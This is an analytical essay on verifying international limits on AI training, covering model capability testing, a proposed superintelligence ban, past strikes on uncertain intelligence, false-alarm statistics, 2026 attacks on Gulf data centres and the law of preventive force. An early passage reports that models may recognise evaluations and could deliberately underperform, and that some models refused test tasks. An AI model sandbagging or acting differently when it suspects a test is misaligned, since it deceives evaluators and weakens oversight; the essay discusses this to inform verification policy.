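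Better tests would narrow these intervals, but they are expensive. Fifty new tasks of 32 hours each, with two people attempting each one, would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and probably cost over a million dollars, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. As models improve, the tasks have to become longer, which raises the cost.

A score also depends on how well the testers draw out a model's abilities. Jaffe and Sherburn gave Opus 5.0 software that made it think for longer between experiments. Its multiplier rose by an estimated 38%, though the uncertainty interval includes no gain. On the tasks they compared, the older model was then statistically indistinguishable from Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused to do one of the eight tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn treated as missing data. A foreign agency might mistake such a refusal for inability.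 Later post-training can also raise a model's abilities, so a low score describes, at most, what the model could do at the time of the test with the software the testers used.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Alignment evaluations examine behaviour rather than capability, and a model that notices a test doesn't necessarily underperform on it. But testers now have to rule out deliberate underperformance before they can trust a low score. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to check the model's reasoning for signs of this. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident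 that the results weren't misleading. An agency in a rival country could hardly rely on access to the model's reasoning or on the developer's answers.

High scores are usually better evidence than low ones, because it is difficult to solve a hard new problem by accident. High scores can still mislead, as Epoch AI found with lucky reruns and memorised papers. Testing can therefore produce false alarms, but it is more likely to miss violations when the owner has a reason to make the model look weak.

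Access may be the biggest obstacle. A rival can test any model on sale. But according to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace of progress had hardly changed apart from one jump, and the acceleration became clear only when the unreleased models were included. Those unreleased models are the ones a government would worry about, and it could test them only with the owner's cooperation or by stealing a copy, which would also give it the capability it feared.

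Cooperation has limits even between friendly parties. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A government that obtained the full file could therefore still face disputes about what the evidence meant.

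### A ban defined by capability

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would define illegal AI systems by their capabilities. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it.

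A ban on superintelligence alone would take effect only once someone had built it, so it makes sense to add traits that appear earlier. But adding them makes the ban broader, and Reason magazine objected to that breadth in November in an article headed *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. The problem is difficult to avoid in any list drafted now. Suppose one hypothetical trait were the ability to speed up AI research. METR's evidence suggests that existing models have it. If the trait were instead the ability to invent training methods as good as those of human researchers, the models that Epoch AI tested would be lawful, but the ban might take effect very late.

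Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. That ban would spare most ordinary products, but applying it would require knowing how a company uses a model, which is even harder for outsiders to determine than what the model can do.

The vagueness may be manageable within one country, because an American regulator, for example, could demand documents from a domestic laboratory, question its staff and test the model. A government applying the same definitions to a foreign laboratory would have none of those powers.

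### Setting limits, confirming suspicions and ordering strikes

Tests are better suited to adjusting a limit on computation than to triggering a strike. To adjust a limit, a treaty body needs to know how fast models of a given size are improving, which it can measure by running the same tasks on one model after another. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in their trend than in the figure for any single model, because an unusual task tends to shift all the scores in the same direction. A trigger depends on the less reliable figure, the level that one model has reached. The treaty body can also correct a mistaken limit the following month.

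Testing could also help inspectors who are already inside a suspected site. Running TasteVal's eight problems six times each would occupy 48 H100s for no more than five days, the same time the 2025 draft treaty gives an accused government to explain itself. At the average cost for Opus 5.5, the runs would cost under $14,000. A high score could confirm that an unauthorised model was as capable as the inspectors feared, and might persuade a divided council to act. A low score shouldn't clear the owner unless the inspectors were confident that they had the right model and had brought out its full ability. The host would worry that foreign inspectors were learning how to build a better model, much as Anthropic worried about its competitors, so the treaty would have to settle in advance who sees what.

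Ordering a strike on a test result alone would require much more. Both sides would need to have accepted the test beforehand, the accuser would need to be able to examine the model, and the score would have to be so high that no plausible error could explain it. By then, copies of the weights might be in several places, and the accuser would probably have enough access to try something less violent first.

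A developer's own announcement would be easier to obtain. Anthropic's filing of 10 November was clear and public, and a government could have adopted that threshold as its trigger without spying. But Anthropic chose how to define the threshold, and the evidence was uncertain enough that it could have concluded either that the threshold had been met or that it hadn't. If such an admission could prompt a strike, companies would have good reason to set thresholds too high for their models to reach, or to stop testing for them.

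## Strikes ordered on uncertain evidence: Sudan, Syria and Iran

A government that can neither inspect a foreign laboratory nor test its models would have to decide whether to strike based on intelligence alone. Governments have already made such decisions about suspected weapons facilities. The United States bombed a factory in Sudan in 1998 and Israel bombed an unfinished building in Syria in 2007, both on secret evidence. By contrast, inspectors had been measuring Iran's enriched uranium for years before Israel and the United States attacked in June 2025, and the uncertainty was mostly about what Iran intended to do with it.

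### Al-Shifa, Sudan, 1998

On 7 August 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. Thirteen days later the United States fired cruise missiles at training camps in Afghanistan and at al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum. The 9/11 Commission's *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults* describes intelligence reports that the plant was making an ingredient of VX nerve gas with Osama bin Laden's financial support. The embassy bombings prompted the attack, but the case for including al-Shifa was that bin Laden might otherwise obtain nerve gas.

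The main physical evidence was a soil sample taken near the plant. The CIA said it had tested positive for EMPTA, a chemical from which VX can be made. Officials told reporters that there was no doubt, and that EMPTA had no other known use. One outside expert told CBS News that soil samples were reliable evidence.

Officials were less certain in private. Mary McCarthy, who was responsible for intelligence programmes at the National Security Council, initially warned Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, that they would need "much better intelligence" before seriously considering any options. She called the plant's link to bin Laden "rather uncertain at this point". Two days before the embassy bombings, the staff of Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, had written that bin Laden "almost certainly" had access to VX from a Sudanese plant. Senior State Department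 officials thought they had received a similar verdict independently, but the 9/11 Commission found that both groups were probably relying on the same report.

The missiles killed one employee and wounded eleven, according to *Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory*, an online reference article. The plant had been the largest of its kind in Khartoum and made medicines for people and animals. American officials conceded that they had not known who owned it until after the attack, according to Reason's *Troubling Questions About Sudan Bombing Go Unanswered*. In 1996, the CIA had withdrawn 100 of its reports on Sudan because it judged them largely fabricated. A spokesperson for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons said that EMPTA had legitimate commercial uses, according to Democracy Now!'s *Empta*.

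The soil sample itself was then disputed. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) reports that the plant's owner commissioned European laboratories to test samples from the ruins. They found neither EMPTA nor EMPA, the substance EMPTA breaks down into. One laboratory added EMPTA to Sudanese soil and recovered less than 2% of it after five days, whereas EMPA probably lasts for years. The Americans had supposedly collected their sample two months before the attack and analysed it a month later. By then very little EMPTA should have been left unless someone had preserved the sample, and the US government released too few details for outsiders to check.

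The owner had an obvious interest in these results, and a plant full of medicine bottles could also have made something else. President Clinton and his main advisers told the 9/11 Commission that their judgement had been right, and they pointed to the soil sample. But the commission knew of no independent evidence for that judgement. Even a sound sample would have shown only that the chemical had been near the plant, not that the plant made it or that bin Laden was going to receive it.

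### Al-Kibar, Syria, 2007

Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near the Euphrates in eastern Syria on 6 September 2007. Israel had made no public threat against the site. Seven months later, in *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), American officials said that Israel considered a Syrian nuclear capability a threat to its existence. They said the building was a reactor within weeks or months of starting up, and that Israel attacked before Syria had loaded any fuel.

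Syrian officials had been in contact with North Korean nuclear specialists since about 1997, and by 2003 American analysts judged that the contacts probably concerned nuclear work. Reports in 2005 pointed to a region of eastern Syria, where analysts then found a large building in satellite images. They could not tell what it was for, because it lacked the external power supply, ventilation and cooling expected of a reactor. Syria had added thin walls and a false roof to hide its shape.

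In spring 2007 the United States obtained dozens of handheld photographs taken inside and outside the building during construction. Analysts checked that the windows, doors and holes in the walls matched the satellite images. They traced one duct from the reactor hall out through a window to where it was visible from above. The photographs showed a steel-lined reactor vessel and an arrangement of tubes like those at Yongbyon, where North Korea makes plutonium.

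The officials told President Bush four things, and gave each a separate level of confidence:

| Claim | Confidence at the time of the strike | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The building was a reactor | High | Photographs that matched the satellite images |
| Syria and North Korea were cooperating on nuclear work | High | A decade of contacts |
| North Koreans were helping to build this reactor | Medium, and higher afterwards | Visits, purchases and a cargo that probably went to the site |
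| Its plutonium was for weapons | Low | No other plausible use, but no direct evidence of a weapons programme |

The officials believed the last claim despite its "low" rating. They had reached it by elimination, since the reactor was badly suited to research and had no power lines. However, they had found no plant nearby for extracting plutonium from used fuel, and no work on a bomb design. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) said that there was "good reason to believe" that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes, but did not mention the low rating.

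Later evidence strengthened the claim about the reactor. When Syria blew up what remained of the building in October 2007, the demolition exposed heavy concrete structures where the analysts' computer model had placed them. Syria then buried the remains. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited in 2008 and found particles of processed uranium, which Syria said had come from Israeli munitions. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. The officials still gave the weapons claim a low rating at the time of their briefing.

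The strength of the evidence for al-Kibar therefore depends on what the trigger for the strike was. The evidence for an undeclared reactor was excellent, but Israel only inferred a weapons programme. The same would apply to a data centre. Suppose, using invented figures, that analysts are 99% sure that a site's chips are running. If they are, the analysts are 90% sure that the chips are training a model, then 70% sure that the training exceeds the limit, and then 50% sure that it is dangerous. Multiplying the first three figures gives a 62% chance of an illegal run, and including the fourth gives a 31% chance of a dangerous one. The draft treaty's presumption about aims lets a government act on the higher figure.

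### Iran, 2012 to 2025

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to around 4% for power stations and about 90% for weapons. The early stages take the most work, so a country that has reached 20% has already done most of the enrichment needed for a bomb.

In September 2012 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up a drawing of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line across it. He said Iran must not finish the medium enrichment, to 20%, needed for one weapon. Analysts estimated that this meant roughly 240 kg of 20% enriched uranium in gas form. Inspectors reported Iran's stock every few months, so both sides could tell how close it was to the line. Iran stayed below it, converting some of the gas to a form used in reactor fuel. The threat may have deterred Iran, although Iran also knew how much more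 it could make before reaching the line.

A 2015 agreement limited Iran's enrichment to 3.67%. The United States left it in 2018, and Iran began enriching to 60% in 2021. By 2022 Iran had enough 60% uranium for one weapon if it enriched the material further. That was well past the point Netanyahu had marked, but no country bombed Iran. At the end of May 2025 the IAEA reported a stock of about 409 kg of 60% uranium, enough for nine bombs by the agency's yardstick of 42 kg each.

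Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. By then the stated red line had changed. Netanyahu accused Iran of taking new steps to turn its uranium into a weapon, and the American government had been demanding that Iran stop all enrichment. American intelligence officials had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a weapon. The head of the IAEA said during the fighting that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to make one. President Trump said he thought Iran had been very close to having a weapon.

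Nearly everyone accepted the figures for the uranium stock, so the disagreement had little to do with measurement. American officials had explained the underlying problem in their 2008 briefing on Syria, by dividing a nuclear weapons programme into fissile material, a means of delivery and warhead design. They believed that Iran had halted only warhead design, and complained that the press had taken this to mean the whole programme. A threshold based on uranium can be exact, but it does not cover warhead design.

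The damage is also hard to assess. An early American military estimate put the delay to Iran's programme at a few months, and the Pentagon later put it at up to two years. Before the attack, inspectors knew the quantity of Iran's enriched uranium to within a few kilograms. They then lost access to the bombed sites, and in November 2025 they still could not verify where the uranium was.

A precise number therefore did not determine when force would be used. A state might likewise announce a limit on AI training FLOP, let a rival exceed it for years, and then attack over something else, such as automated research. The rival would have learned from the first violations that the limit was safe to ignore.

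### What would remain of a training run

An inspector can weigh a cylinder of enriched uranium and send a sample to a laboratory. Tiny particles remain on walls and equipment for years, so a country that has secretly enriched uranium has trouble removing every trace. Nerve-gas chemicals are harder to check for, but an investigator could still look for EMPA long after the EMPTA that produced it had gone.

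A chip used for a month on a prohibited training run is physically the same as one used to answer customers' questions. The run leaves behind a file of weights, which the owner can copy or delete, along with logs, electricity bills and the memories of staff. Tamper-resistant records on the chips would be the closest equivalent to a lasting chemical trace, but robust versions do not exist yet.

A lack of physical evidence would matter most after a mistaken strike. Journalists and chemists could examine al-Shifa's ruins, and Syria's attempt to remove the evidence at al-Kibar exposed more of it. But a missile that destroyed a data centre might also destroy its logs. If the owner said that the site had been running chatbots and the attacker said that it had been training a dangerous model, the rubble might not show who was right. To prove its innocence, the owner would need copies of the records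 elsewhere, and the attacker would have reason to call them forgeries.

AI training also leaves less time to collect evidence. The United States followed Syria's contacts for years and had several months to decide what to do after it received the photographs. Iran's uranium stock grew from one quarterly report to the next. A month passed before anyone analysed the soil from al-Shifa, and in that time a thousand H100s could reach the draft treaty's training ceiling twice.

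### How often a flagged site would be guilty

When violations are rare, most flagged sites can be innocent, as in the earlier example of 200 clusters. A second check can change that. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the world has 1,000 large clusters and 2 are in violation. Surveillance flags 90% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

- Violators flagged: 2 × 0.90 = 1.8
- Lawful clusters flagged: 998 × 0.01 = 10.0
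- Share of flagged clusters that are guilty: 1.8 / 11.8 = 15%

A government that attacked all 12 flagged sites would hit about ten that were not in violation. If 20 clusters were in violation instead of 2, the share of flagged sites in violation would rise to 65%. When nearly everyone obeys a treaty, each alarm is therefore more likely to be false, even with equally accurate surveillance.

Suppose a second check, equally accurate and completely independent, examines only the 12 flagged sites. It confirms 90% of the 1.8 violators, which leaves 1.62, and wrongly flags 1% of the 10 lawful clusters, which leaves 0.1. Violators then make up 1.62 / 1.72, or 94%, of the sites still flagged, so the second check seems to turn a poor case for a strike into a strong one. But 19% of violators now go undetected, because each check misses a tenth of the violators it examines.

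The weak assumption is that the two checks are independent, meaning that a lawful cluster wrongly flagged by the first is no more likely than any other lawful cluster to be wrongly flagged by the second. In practice, whatever made the site look suspicious to one agency will often make it look suspicious to another. A company might keep an ordinary data centre secret to protect it from thieves, install its own power supply and refuse to answer questions. Satellite analysts and economic analysts would both wrongly flag the site because of these same features.

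The table shows what happens if the second check still catches 90% of violators but repeats more of the first one's mistakes:

| Chance of repeating a false flag | Lawful clusters flagged twice | Share of twice-flagged clusters that are guilty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.1 | 94% |
| 10% | 1.0 | 62% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 25% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 15% |

In the last row the second check treats guilty and innocent sites alike, so it adds nothing to the first.

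Al-Shifa is a real example of this. The White House staff and the State Department appeared to have reached the same conclusion independently, but if both relied on one report, their agreement added no evidence to it. At al-Kibar, the photographs and satellite images came from different sources, and analysts could check details in each against the other. Counting a repeated report as a second one is the dangerous mistake, since in the illustration the difference is between 15% and 94%.

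Allied intelligence services would find it hard to check evidence about AI training independently, because they share reports and may buy images from the same satellite companies. An informant and a set of stolen files might both come from one unhappy employee, or from a third country that wanted its rival's data centre bombed. The best second check would be one that fails for different reasons from the first. If satellite images raised the suspicion, for example, testimony from someone who had seen the training code would add more than images from a second satellite.

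### How much certainty to require

Let p be the probability that a site is guilty, F the harm of hitting an innocent site, and M the harm that a strike on a guilty one would avert. The expected benefit of a strike is p × M, and the expected harm is (1 − p) × F. The benefit is larger when

p > F / (F + M)

If F and M are equal, the government should be more than 50% sure. If M is nine times F, 10% is enough. If M is a ninth of F, the government needs 90%.

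Officials seldom write this down, but they reason in a similar way. Berger told the 9/11 Commission that he had considered what would happen if they spared al-Shifa and terrorists released nerve gas in the New York subway two weeks later. He was thinking about M, and this made weak evidence seem sufficient. A defence of the strike in The New York Review of Books (2002) argued similarly, accusing a critic of caring more about European reactions than about pre-empting a possible attack with a weapon of mass destruction. Clinton removed another Sudanese target from the list, a tannery that officials thought belonged to bin Laden, because destroying it would kill uninvolved people without doing bin Laden much harm. M was small for the tannery, and better evidence about its owner would hardly have changed the decision.

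With AI, people disagree about M by factors of thousands or millions. If a mistaken strike on a nuclear power has a 1% chance of starting a war that kills 100 million people, F is a million expected deaths. M depends on how likely the violation is to kill all 8 billion people and how likely a strike is to prevent that.

| Chance that the violation would kill everyone | Chance that a strike prevents it | M, in expected deaths | Certainty of guilt needed |
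|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 2 billion | 0.05% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 4 million | 20% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 400,000 | 71% |
| 1 in 1 million | 50% | 4,000 | 99.6% |

Two ministers might agree that a flagged site is 15% likely to be in violation and still disagree completely about whether to attack it. A minister who accepts the first row would attack at once, while one who accepts the last row would want more certainty than even two independent checks can give. Better intelligence about the site would not resolve their disagreement, because it is about what the violation could lead to.

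They would also disagree about where to draw the line. Someone with a very high M will want an early, broad trigger, such as the construction of an undeclared cluster, and will accept the false alarms, while someone with a low M will want to wait for proof of a dangerous model.

The first row also shows where the rule fails. Any cluster in the illustration has a 0.2% chance of being in violation before anyone has looked at it, which already exceeds 0.05%. Taken literally, the rule would favour bombing all 1,000 clusters without any surveillance. But F would not stay fixed, because it includes only a small risk of war, and bombing hundreds of lawful sites would almost certainly start one. People who believe M is very high still have good reason to want evidence, because each mistaken strike makes the next one more damaging and the agreement harder to keep.

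The table is also too favourable to the attacker because it counts the risk of war only when the site is innocent. A nuclear power might retaliate just as fiercely for the loss of a guilty one. If the risk is the same in both cases, one has to subtract F from M, and the certainty required becomes F divided by the original M. This raises the threshold from 20% to 25% in the second row and to more than 100% in the third, which means a strike there would do more harm than good even if guilt were certain.

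The essays in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, show how much experts differ on M. The political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not let a country disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival, because nobody could test such an attack and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons unpredictably. If he is right, a rival's success would be much less dangerous, at least militarily. Miles Brundage warns that a state which believes its deterrent is about to fail may feel compelled to strike first. These views are compatible, because leaders act on their own estimate of M. As Karl Mueller argues in the same collection, the fear of a disarming attack could cause a war even if such an attack were technically impossible.

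Earlier research by RAND, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, found that a preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think the first country to develop it will keep its lead. As Import AI points out, explaining AI's possible power to leaders may help them prepare, but it also raises their estimate of M, so they will require less evidence before striking. Resilience has the opposite effect, because a country that could withstand a rival's AI-enabled attack, as Frelinger and Mueller recommend, would have less to gain from striking and could wait for proof.

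M also falls if a strike only delays the project. The second and third rows of the table differ only in the chance that the attack prevents the disaster, and this difference raises the certainty needed from 20% to 71%. Syria did not rebuild its reactor, but the analyst David Makovsky told Russell in 2012 not to count on repeating that apparent success in Iran. Syria had depended on one building and on North Korean help, whereas Iran had several sites and its own experts. An AI project is closer to the Iranian case, because its researchers may survive and copies of its weights may be stored elsewhere.

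Delay can be valuable if governments use it to negotiate or to improve safety, but it can also make the next attempt harder to find. If training becomes three times as efficient every year, a run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 after a two-year delay. The owner might then hide it in a site too small for foreign intelligence services to notice.

### Inspections, notice and a hotline

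Governments can also lower the number of false alarms. If inspectors could visit enough sites to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, 64% of the flags from a single check in the illustration would be correct. Inspection also fails for different reasons than satellite surveillance does, so a cooling system that looks suspicious from above will not mislead an inspector who can read the job logs.

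Advance notice of large training runs would help in a simpler way, by explaining lawful activity that would otherwise cause many of the false alarms. If notices accounted for eight of the ten lawful clusters in the illustration, the guilty share of suspected clusters would rise from 15% to 47%. A violator could file a false notice, so notices would need some form of check, but states would have fewer unexplained sites to inspect.

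For much the same reason, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. Such notice has to reach the people who raise the alarm. In 1995 Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile because nobody had told them about the launch, which Norway had announced. Notice of a training run would likewise have to reach the analysts watching the site before they warned a minister.

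Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that ordinary arms control can do much of this. They note that nuclear technology has visible infrastructure and few civilian uses, while civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. Monitoring AI closely enough would expose economic and military secrets. They propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel that would require military AI to carry verifiable marks or run on distinct hardware. That could reduce false alarms about declared military systems, but it would help less with a secret training run, because its owner would leave the marks off.

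The United States and China may each be unwilling to show restraint first. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, published in June 2026, models their race as a game. In its simplest version, both countries grow fastest if they cooperate, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does, so both choose sabotage. Repeated contact can change such a game, because a country that cheats today can expect to suffer for it later. For this reason, an essay from Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, recommends small practical steps and cites the Cold War hotlines.

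The two governments took one such step in September 2026. After a summit in the United States between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" in both places. The next round of the dialogue was due by November. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

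The channel could help before a strike only if the accuser learned something from the answers. A government asked whether a site is training a prohibited model will deny it either way, so the denial alone should leave p unchanged. An offer that a guilty state would be reluctant to make is better evidence. For instance, the owner could switch the site off for two days while the governments talked, and the accuser could confirm from thermal images that it had cooled. The pause would stop any training run at that site and give both sides time to arrange a visit, though it would not prove innocence.

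An accuser that uses the channel to ask about a site reveals its suspicion to the other government, and may also reveal how it found the site. A violator with several sites could then shut that one down and continue at the others. An accuser that expects this may say nothing and gather more evidence, or attack without warning. The two governments should therefore agree in advance on which events call for a message, how soon the other side must reply, and what it should offer besides a denial.

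## The 2026 attacks on Gulf data centres and the law on striking computing sites

Iran attacked data centres with drones six months before the United States and China announced their channel for AI incidents. It was fighting an ordinary war, not enforcing a limit on AI training. The attacks are still relevant to such limits because they led lawyers to work out in some detail when a computing site can be a lawful target.

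### The attacks and the reasons for them

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The next day, Iranian Shahed 136 drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). A drone that struck nearby damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain. *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis by Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt in Just Security, notes that this drone may have narrowly missed the building or had another target. According to *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), these were the first documented deliberate attacks on commercial data centres in a military operation.

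The strikes started fires and cut power, and the firefighters' water did further damage. The attacks knocked out two of AWS's three UAE data-centre zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region, Fortune's *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reported. Chan (2026), in *Iran’s revenge*, described the effects as localised and limited, whereas CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* called them extensive. Both descriptions may be fair, because Chan was comparing the disruption with earlier AWS software failures that had spread worldwide. Amazon's sites in the UAE and Bahrain were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026).

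Iranian media said the purpose of the attacks was to identify the centres' role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Klonowska and Schmitt could not see how a drone strike would establish that. The Intercept paraphrases the statement as an attempt to highlight that role. On that reading, the statement would be an accusation rather than an admission that Iran didn't know what the role was.

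On 11 March, a strike in Tehran hit a building linked to Bank Sepah, which pays the salaries of much of Iran's military. The Jerusalem Post called it the bank's data centre, but Reuters' *Iran threatens to target banks linked to US, Israel* (2026) cited an Iranian agency that called it an administrative building. Iran blamed the United States and Israel. The bank's online services were down afterwards, but an apparent cyberattack had begun disrupting them the day before, so the strike can't explain the whole outage. Also on 11 March, an outlet close to Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 sites in the region that it called legitimate targets. The sites belonged to companies such as Microsoft, Google and Nvidia.

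In April, Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened to destroy the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi if the United States went ahead with threatened attacks on Iranian civilian infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). The campus, a project of OpenAI and its partners, is designed for 500,000 Nvidia chips. The threat, quoted in eWeek's *Iran Threatens 'Annihilation' of OpenAI’s $30B Stargate Data Center in Abu Dhabi*, covered energy and technology companies in the region with American shareholders and did not mention what the chips would compute.

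Amazon's Bahrain operations were disrupted again in late March and at the start of April. Sputnik's *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain* (2026) reported that the Guards announced another strike there on 21 July, in response to American attacks on the construction site of the Darkhovin nuclear power plant. They called the facility the "digital eye" of the American military's regional command, according to The New Arab's *Gulf data centres targeted by Iran* (2026).

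Iran's reasons were therefore military support, retaliation and economic pressure. None of the attacks was meant to stop anyone from training a model, so they set no precedent for enforcing a training limit. They do show that a government can put a large data centre out of action for months without a sophisticated weapon. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the UAE is rethinking a five-gigawatt AI complex for that reason.

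### Whether a state may use force at all

Lawyers ask separately whether a state may use force on another state's territory and whether it may attack a particular building. The answers are independent, so an aggressor and a state defending itself must both choose lawful targets.

The UN Charter bans states from using or threatening force against each other. The Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, by the legal scholars Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, lists three exceptions: the affected state consents, the Security Council authorises the force, or a state is defending itself against an actual or imminent armed attack. Because the ban covers threats, announcing a red line can itself be unlawful. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that a threat to use force is illegal if using that force would be illegal.

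Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers read that literally. Others accept self-defence against an attack that is about to begin, and usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada in 1837. British forces crossed the Niagara River, seized the ship and burned it. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, later wrote that such an act could be justified only by a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

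The dispute is over whether self-defence extends beyond imminent attacks to more distant dangers. Many lawyers call action against an imminent attack "pre-emptive" and action against a more distant danger "preventive", but usage varies. *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus Ad Bellum Necessity* defends what it calls pre-emptive self-defence against threats that are not imminent, and describes its own position as "highly provocative". The Security Council took the stricter view in 1981, when it unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of Osirak, the strike that Yudkowsky cites as a precedent for attacking a data centre.

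The draft treaty invokes Article 51 and adds that, because of the scale and speed of the danger, self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions". In the earlier example, a company breaks the limit to train a translation model, and the treaty would presume that it was trying to build superintelligence. No government is about to attack anyone with that model, and even a proven attempt to build superintelligence is not a plan for an armed attack.

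Scher and colleagues worry most about a company losing control of its AI, which nobody would intend. If the AI then killed people, the company's government would not have decided to attack anyone, just as a government whose dam bursts has not attacked the country downstream. International law has a separate plea of necessity for such grave dangers, but it also requires an imminent peril, and most lawyers think it cannot excuse the use of force.

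Defenders of the treaty can reply that the *Caroline* test exists to stop states from using force while they still have alternatives. If destroying the chips is the only remaining option that could work, they can argue, waiting for a visible attack would defeat the purpose of self-defence. Britain and the United States have moved partway toward this view, since both treat the likelihood of a later chance to act as one factor in judging imminence.

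I think this is the best legal argument for the draft, but it doesn't justify a strike based on a compute threshold. It still assumes that someone is preparing an attack. It also requires a judgement that there will be no later chance to act, and a project having just passed 10^24 FLOP does not show that.

Corn and Jensen concluded that China's development of AI was "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States. They were writing in 2024 about China's AI work in general, not about a superintelligence, which could present different facts. They focused mainly on cyber sabotage, and think that corrupting an AI project's training data, for example, would probably not count as a use of force. They also think a carefully designed operation might break no rule. The lower steps of MAIM's escalation ladder are therefore much easier to defend legally than the strike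 near the top.

### A bid for dominance as an act of war

Hendrycks and Khoja focus on a state's pursuit of power rather than the risk of an accident. The RAND analysts had called threats to sabotage a rival's AI "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the analysts mistake self-defence for aggression. They argue that the state pursuing total dominance is the coercive one, that its pursuit can be considered an act of war, and that a threat of sabotage can be a proportionate response.

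Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, however, the test is whether there is an armed attack, not an "act of war". States have not generally treated a rival's growing strength as an armed attack, even when the rival was acquiring nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) itself calls the response "preventive sabotage", and in the more common legal usage preventive action is harder to justify than pre-emptive action.

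Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect norms to adapt, and point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. They could be right, because customary international law changes when enough states act in a new way and claim a right to do so. But the prospect of a future rule would not make a strike lawful now. The new rule would also apply to every state, so if an American company automated its research first, China could cite the rule to justify bombing a data centre in Texas.

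A government convinced that a training run could end humanity would probably strike even if the UN Charter prohibited it. The strike's legality would still affect what happened next. If it was not lawful self-defence, it would itself be an armed attack, and the country it hit would have a right to defend itself against the attacker. Other governments would also have to decide which side to help.

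### Consent and the Security Council

A treaty could justify strikes among its members by consent instead of self-defence. The draft comes close, since members promise not to treat measured Protective Actions as aggression and not to retaliate. But this is not quite consent to a strike, and the draft could add that consent explicitly.

Even explicit consent might fail when it was needed. A government whose data centre was about to be hit would probably say it no longer consented, and lawyers disagree about whether a state can bind itself in advance to accept force that it opposes at the time. The promise in the draft also covers only "measured" actions that meet the treaty's other requirements. If the accused state denied breaking any limit, it would also deny having consented to this strike, so the dispute about consent would turn on the same contested evidence.

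The treaty could not establish consent to a strike by a country that never joined, because under the general law of treaties an agreement creates no obligations for an outside state unless that state accepts them. A coalition may refuse to sell chips to a non-member, but it cannot remove that country's protection under the UN Charter. The same problem arises with a country that has left the treaty, although the draft says former members remain exposed to Protective Actions.

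Scher and colleagues cite the UN sanctions on North Korea as a precedent for that clause. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions, under Resolution 1718 after the 2006 nuclear test, so they show the Council's authority over states outside a treaty, not the treaty members' authority over them.

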